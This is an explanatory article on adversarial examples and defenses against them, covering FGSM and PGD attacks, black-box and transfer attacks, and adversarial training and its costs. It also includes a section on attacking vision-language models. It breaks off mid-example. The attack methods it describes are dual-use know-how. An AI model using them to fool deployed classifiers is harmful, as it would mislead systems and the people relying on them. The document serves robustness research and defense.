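# Defenses against adversarial examples: adversarial training, admission control, and why none is universal

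## What adversarial examples are and how defenses are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, although the right answer has not changed. In the usual illustration, a model correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then shifts the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model gives a different label, often with high confidence. Models that transcribe speech, filter email or detect malicious software have the same weakness. Physical objects can also be adversarial examples. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a case in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

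Deliberate evasion of classifiers is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found a nearly identical, misclassified image for every image and every network they studied. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

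### Definition and budget

Suppose a classifier f assigns an input x to its correct class y. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for f at x if

- f(x′) ≠ y, so the model now gets it wrong;
- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the change is no larger than a stated limit;
- x′ is still a valid input, which for an image means that every pixel value stays within the legal range.

Croce and Hein (2020) give essentially this definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness…*. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. None of the three conditions depends on what the picture really shows, so the definition works only if ε is too small for any permitted change to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took their budgets from earlier literature on the understanding that they were this small. They also concede that resisting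 small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker may ignore the budget.

The distance d is usually one of three norms, which measure the size of the changes to an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker alter every pixel slightly, an ℓ1 budget suits an attacker who alters a few pixels a lot, and an ℓ2 budget falls in between.

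The most common ℓ∞ budget in the literature is 8/255. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets each red, green and blue value change by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

A robustness figure cannot be interpreted without its norm and its ε, because a change that is small in one norm can be large in another. CIFAR-10, a common dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. Changing every number by 8 levels gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. This is more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Changing a single number by 100 levels stays within that ℓ2 budget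 but is about twelve times the ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels.

### How small changes add up

It is odd at first sight that a change nobody can see should overturn a model's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

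Suppose a positive score means "cat". An attacker can lower the score by subtracting ε from every input value that has a positive weight and adding ε to every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that value's weight. If the average weight size is m, the total drop across n input values is ε·m·n.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. An image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.46, and the model no longer classifies it as a cat. If the attacker chose each direction by coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.017, about 55 times smaller, which is why random noise is much less harmful than a chosen perturbation of the same size. The shift from a chosen perturbation also grows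 in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays the same.

Goodfellow and his co-authors checked this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. That budget would be large for photographs, but these digits are close to pure black and white, and people could still read them after the change.

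### Two standard attacks

The same idea carries over to neural networks by way of the loss, a number that training tries to make small and that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input value, showing how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

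1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the image x, with its correct label y.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
3. Set x′ = x + ε·sign(g), and trim any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

On a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst change that the ℓ∞ budget allows. On a deep network it only approximates the worst change, but with ε = 0.25 it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

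It is uncertain whether linearity causes adversarial examples in deep networks, despite the success of FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and that the networks inherit the weakness of linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that networks are significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews rival accounts, including the view that models rely on features that predict the label but that a small change can flip. The arithmetic of the linear example is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it is better taken as a reason to expect adversarial examples in high dimensions than as a full explanation.

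If the loss curves, one big step is a crude way to climb it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient there and move a small distance α in the direction of its signs.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If computing time allows, restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

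Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used an early relative of this attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted online later. They got malicious PDF files past a malware detector by descending the gradient of its score, projecting back to a distance limit whenever a step went beyond it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the version above the standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This held up fairly well as a rule of thumb, but the evaluations below show that it failed for models on which PGD itself works badly.

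### What the attacker knows

Both attacks need the model's gradients, which an outsider may not have. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). What the attacker can change depends on the application. Changes to an image usually have to stay within a budget, measured by some norm, whereas someone disguising malware has to keep the program working.

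NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might, for example, know the model's architecture but not its trained weights. The white-box assumption is strong, but researchers test under it to find the worst case. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they target, are white-box attacks.

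Restricting attackers to black-box access gives only limited protection. If the system returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the scores. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong and move it toward the original input along the boundary between the two answers. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

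An attacker sometimes doesn't need to query the target, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model often fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and sends the results to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A neural network with two hidden layers misclassified 35.9% of the examples made against a simple linear classifier with an average distortion of 0.1, but made no errors when the distortion was random noise of the same size. The rate varied widely between pairs of models, and examples made against that same network fooled a somewhat larger one only 6.6% of the time. Examples also transferred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier,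 and so are vulnerable to changes in the same directions. In their tests, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a defended model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under *every* change within the budget. An input that the model misclassifies even when unaltered counts against both.

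Nobody can compute the ideal figure for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs on which it failed. That share is an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The results below, from Mądry and colleagues, are all for one CIFAR-10 model they trained on PGD examples, with a budget of 8/255.

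| Attack | Made against | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the model itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Testing this model only with adversarial examples made for an ordinary network would have made it look almost immune. Testing errors, such as tuning an attack badly, nearly always make a defense look better than it is, and the person tuning the attack is often the person who proposed the defense.

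Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the need for manual tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. The first two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The first maximizes the usual loss, whose gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic when a model is almost certain of its answer. A designer can make any model almost certain by multiplying its output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The second version therefore maximizes a ratio of differences between scores, in which the constant cancels out. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries.

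Testing with varied attacks can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. One CIFAR-10 model in the AutoAttack tests had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack but 0% against the second. Across 49 models from published defense papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of the Mądry group's own CIFAR-10 model fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

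RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset. They exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimization problem for each prediction, because standard attacks give unreliable results on them. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and shows the lowest robust accuracy found so far. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but objected that it lists no ordinary models, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy a defense loses. Its figures are also only upper bounds on true robust accuracy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

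### Families of defense

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Admission control leaves the model unchanged and accepts or rejects each input together with the model's output on it, often using a detector that flags suspicious inputs. Purification tries to remove any perturbation from every input before it reaches the model. Many early defenses turned out to rely on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Certified defenses prove, for a given input, that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer.

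## Adversarial training: how it works and how far it has come

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples as early as 2014. The version of adversarial training in use today comes from Mądry and colleagues, who defined what a robust model should achieve and derived a training method from that definition.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the worst loss that an attacker could cause there:

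min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input with correct label y, L is the loss, δ is a perturbation, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of perturbations within the budget, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. If an image has a loss of 0.1 unmodified and 2.5 after the worst permitted change, this objective uses 2.5 where ordinary training would use 0.1.

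The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately, and the designer's problem is the outer minimum. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee requires knowing the true maximum, but training uses only the worst change that PGD finds. The resulting model therefore resists known attacks but has not been proven robust to all permitted changes.

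### The training loop

In practice, training repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of labeled training images, often 128 of them.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, within a budget of 8 levels.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and find its gradient with respect to the weights.
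4. Move the weights slightly against that gradient, discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

The attack has to run again each time because the network keeps changing, and a perturbation that fooled it earlier may no longer work. Seven attack steps require seven gradient computations in addition to the one that updates the weights, so each pass through the data takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

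Step 3 does not obviously work, because changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation, and lowering the loss at the old worst point may not lower it at the new one. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization. It implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, since common network components put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

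The size of the network also matters. A robust classifier has to label every point in a box around each image correctly, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes than labeling the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, their best network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The same design, trained only on unaltered digits, fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

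### Why one-step training can collapse

Replacing PGD with FGSM in step 2 would save most of the extra computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested several ways of doing this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They then attacked each model with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
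| FGSM from the unaltered image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training, even on the training images. FGSM uses the gradient at its starting point to predict the loss across the whole budget, then takes one large step. A network can learn a curved loss surface on which that step lands somewhere harmless while other points within the budget still cause errors. The training loss is then low, and only a multi-step attack reveals the problem.

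Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it adds variety. Without a random start, FGSM changes every value by exactly ε or not at all, and the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this idea with a modified form of ten-step PGD training. It concluded that variety was not the crucial factor, since the modified form reached 50.64% robust accuracy against 50.48% for the standard form. It proposes instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the gradient is a better guide over short distances.

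The table fits the second explanation well. With a limit of 8/255, an FGSM perturbation that starts from the unaltered CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 reduces the typical length to about 1.54. A step of 16/255 pushes every value back to the limit and restores the length to 1.74, and the model trained with it collapsed. But the longer step also removes the variety, so the two explanations are hard to separate on this evidence alone.

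A random start does not solve the problem. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that it fails at larger budgets, and in the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) it only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Stopping training when accuracy under PGD drops preserves some robustness. The first model in the table, stopped this way, had 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

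The inner attack doesn't have to find the worst perturbation every time, but it must be good enough that the network cannot lower its training loss by learning to resist only that attack. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong attacks only for testing, not for training. Their one-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while seven-step PGD with the same time-saving techniques took about 17. To check that the robustness was real, they took small digit classifiers and computed the exact share of images that no perturbation within a budget of 0.1 could flip. It was 96.8% with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, though, the seven-step model in the table is more than four points ahead of the best one-step model.

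### TRADES: a separate weight for robustness

The Mądry objective has no term for unaltered inputs, so a designer cannot directly choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong even when nobody has altered them. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a boundary between classes that a permitted change can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

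min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output on the unaltered input, and x′ ranges over all inputs within the budget around x. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the model's outputs on the altered and unaltered inputs, and doesn't involve the correct label. Training follows the same loop as before, except that PGD now searches for the x′ whose output differs most from f(x). The search starts from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

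The weight 1/λ sets how much a change in the output costs compared with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a modest network on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights, and robust accuracy rose at every increase while clean accuracy fell. Three of their settings show the range:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
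| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

TRADES is ordinary training when the weight is zero. If the weight is extremely large, the easiest solution is a useless model that gives the same output for every input, so no perturbation can change its output.

On a larger network with a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the Mądry group's model under the same attack. A TRADES entry also came first among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition in which the attackers saw only the models' answers. A later experiment suggested that a better loss function was not the reason for the nearly ten-point improvement over the Mądry group's model.

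### Robust overfitting

Training a deep network for longer than necessary usually doesn't make it worse on new images, even once it has memorized the training set, but longer adversarial training can make it less robust on them. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the network was still getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. They call this robust overfitting. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of one-step training, and it also affects models trained with many attack steps.

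The effect appeared on all four image datasets tested, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% by the end of training.

The peak of 56.8% is slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Most of its apparent lead over plain PGD training had therefore come from stopping at the right moment, and they found the same for nearly all the improvements published around that time. Both peak figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test images to choose the stopping point, but this doesn't affect the comparison much, since both methods had the same advantage. TRADES is still widely used, and one reason to prefer it is that the designer can set the balance between the two kinds of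 accuracy.

Rice and colleagues looked for a better remedy than stopping early. They tried smoother training schedules, penalties on large weights, networks of different sizes, and training images altered by masking out patches or blending pairs of pictures. None of these did significantly better. Adding unlabeled images did produce more robust models at some points in training, but the results varied wildly from one pass through the data to the next.

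### Extra and synthetic data

More data helps because it gives the network less opportunity to memorize. A large network can learn to protect the box around each training image without learning anything that protects a new image, especially when it is trained on the same images hundreds of times. With more distinct images, learning rules that also hold for unseen images becomes a better way to reduce the training loss. The extra images don't all need human labels. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the second term of TRADES can use unlabeled images because it compares two outputs of the model.

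Collecting millions of suitable photographs is hard, so researchers began to generate images instead. Earlier work used an older diffusion model, a type of model that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model that produced more realistic images. The resulting classifier reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which was 4.58 points above the previous record and also higher than models trained on additional real photographs.

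Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues later trained a model on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Diffusion models may also have uses beyond generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that a classifier becomes more robust if training also pushes its internal representations of images toward those of a diffusion model, and that this helped across several datasets and settings.

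### The record on CIFAR-10

The table below tracks robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first two figures come from a weaker attack than the others, so they somewhat overstate robustness.

| Year | Model | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 2019 | TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 56.6% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 70.7% |
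| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | AutoAttack | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, best model in *VanillaBench* | AutoAttack | 75.3% |

The last row shows the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* surveyed in July 2026. It scores 75.28%, compared with an average of 53.44% for all 98, and has the same network design as the Bartoldson group's record model. None of the models dates from after 2024, so this leaderboard had not recorded any progress for well over a year.

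Much of the rise comes from larger networks and more data. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small standard network, ResNet-18, with ten-step PGD and no additional images. It reached 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of the Mądry group's much wider network from nine years earlier. Adding a small component that they designed to rescale signals inside the network raised this to 47.28%.

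The new component seemed to add 9.5 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD but added only 3 under AutoAttack. Two of the seven earlier components in the comparison improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack.

### Scaling and the plateau near 90%

If size and data have brought most of the gains, more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

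loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they get. Poorer images make E larger and also change the second term.

The formulas showed that the previous record model was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old model, which had 267 million weights. The best way to use more computing depends on the quality of the images. With the worst images, ten times the computing was best used to train a network about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many images. With good images, the factors were about 3.6 and 2.7. Using the formulas, the group trained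 a very deep network on 500 million images and reached 73.71%.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the group estimates would keep 25,000 high-end chips busy for 3,000 years. Their record model took more than 10²¹ operations. The exact figure deserves little weight, because an extrapolation over that many orders of magnitude is fragile and all the networks belonged to one family. The result is still strong evidence that current methods will not approach 90% through scale alone.

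To find out why the curve might flatten, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have got right the 7,371 images that the model did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 classified 44% of the altered images correctly, which would make its overall accuracy 85.31% on the same assumption.

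The group judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer matched the picture. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants named the right class, or if one did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. In the others, the attack had left nothing clearly recognizable. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

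This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what an image shows. On the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, it sometimes does. Perfect robust accuracy is then impossible, and also undesirable, because a model could achieve it only by misclassifying some pictures. However, the human test was small, and all three participants worked on the study. The number of invalid images also depends on the model under attack. An attack on an ordinary network usually adds what looks like noise, while an attack on a robust one often has to alter the visible object to succeed. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly coincidence. Invalid images account for only 727 of the model's 2,629 errors, so most of the gap still comes from the model's mistakes on valid images.

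Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied how robustness varies with the amount of training data in a different setting. They compared 36 existing image models, nearly all with ordinary training, on datasets of between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacker had no access to the model and made visible changes to the image, such as overlaying geometric patterns, blurring it or changing its artistic style. On average, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2 percentage point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4 point drop. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, a factor of about 18,000, would reduce attack success about as much as a single tenfold increase in model size.

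Those two effects are hard to separate, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, was trained on a carefully selected collection of images. Attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time, and models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did almost as well. These results are weak evidence about ℓ∞ attacks, but they are consistent with the Bartoldson group's finding that large numbers of poor images are of limited use.

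### Vision-language models and time to reason

Most of this work concerns small images sorted into ten classes. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tested whether more capable models could resist attacks by reasoning for longer. They studied vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, using Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images altered within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 to fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. In an earlier study by Zaremba and colleagues, these images fooled o1-v, an OpenAI reasoning model, 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

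McDonald and colleagues compared this with three versions of LLaVA, a much smaller open model. One had no adversarial training, one (FARE) had light adversarial training of only the part that processes images, and one (Delta2) had adversarial training throughout. Each version described the altered images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, chose the class from the descriptions alone. With descriptions from an adversarially trained version, Claude did better at low reasoning effort than o1-v did at its maximum. With descriptions from the ordinary LLaVA, more reasoning didn't help because the descriptions lacked the information Claude needed; one, for example, described a water bird as a person swimming.

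A second test had the LLaVA models pick the right label from 30 options, with or without writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Altered images, direct answer | Altered images, with reasoning | Unaltered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 38.0% | 44.5% | 82.0% |
| FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

The alterations did not reduce Delta2's accuracy, although it was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images. Delta2 resisted them partly because the Attack-Bard images were built against other models, and perturbations made for ordinary networks transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones, as the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 results had already shown. But Delta2 also held up better when McDonald and colleagues attacked each model directly with PGD. With a very large budget of 64/255, the attack needed about 6 steps on average to make LLaVA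 give a chosen wrong answer, and about 25 for Delta2. When the prompt repeated an instruction to resist the attack five times, a crude way of using more computation on the answer, the averages were 7 steps for LLaVA and 63 for Delta2.

The frontier models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study's more lasting finding is that extra reasoning and adversarial training work best together. McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the Attack-Bard images. Reasoning for thousands of words made it significantly more robust only after they adversarially trained the part that processes images.

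## What a robust model costs in accuracy and computing

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes more computing. *VanillaBench* measured this loss of accuracy by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones.

### The accuracy gap on public benchmarks

The models cover four settings, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The gaps in clean accuracy below are averages, in percentage points.

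| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matching architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

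For a CIFAR-10 model with 96% accuracy, a loss of 7.59 points raises the error rate from 4% to 11.6%, so the model makes nearly three times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

The best and median figures come from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The gap to the best model matters to someone who can deploy any model, but it reflects differences in architecture and training data as well as the defense. The median depends on which results people submitted. Accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard ranges from 38.1%, for models that saw only one or a few examples of each class, to 91.0%, and comparing with the median instead of the best entry cuts the gap almost in half. Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model of its own year changes little, because the records for ordinary models are several years old.

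Matching the architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of the 184 matches use a related network as a proxy for the baseline. WideResNet-70-16, a popular design for robust models, has no published ordinary accuracy, so *VanillaBench* uses the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger network would probably do better, so the proxy probably understates the loss in accuracy. One robust model in the ℓ2 setting beats this baseline by 0.17 points.

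On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to err in the other direction. The most robust model there has 75.13% clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* puts it 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly what the same proxy scores on CIFAR-10, so it looks like a CIFAR-10 score used by mistake. The similar WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and with that as the baseline the gap would be 5.6 points. Excluding all proxies lowers the average CIFAR-100 gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points, but leaves only ten models. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ gap barely changes, at 7.92 points. All 30 ImageNet models are matched directly, so their average gap of 8.52 points is the most dependable.

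Training the same network with and without adversarial examples shows how much accuracy adversarial training loses. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and seven-step PGD training on one WideResNet design. Clean accuracy was lower with PGD training, falling from 95.01% to 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.84% to 59.87% on CIFAR-100. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) varied the perturbation budget on a smaller network. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.20% with ordinary training, 89.64% with a budget of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. At 8/255, mixing unaltered images into every batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

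Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points above the average for all 98 models. Larger networks and more data have raised both clean and robust accuracy.

### A task on which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss may be inevitable whatever the training method, and constructed a simple task on which they could prove it. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

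- One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on +η if the label is +1 and on −η if it is −1.

Suppose d is 900 and η is 0.1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. That puts its mean three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. On clean inputs, the weak features together predict the label more accurately than the reliable one does.

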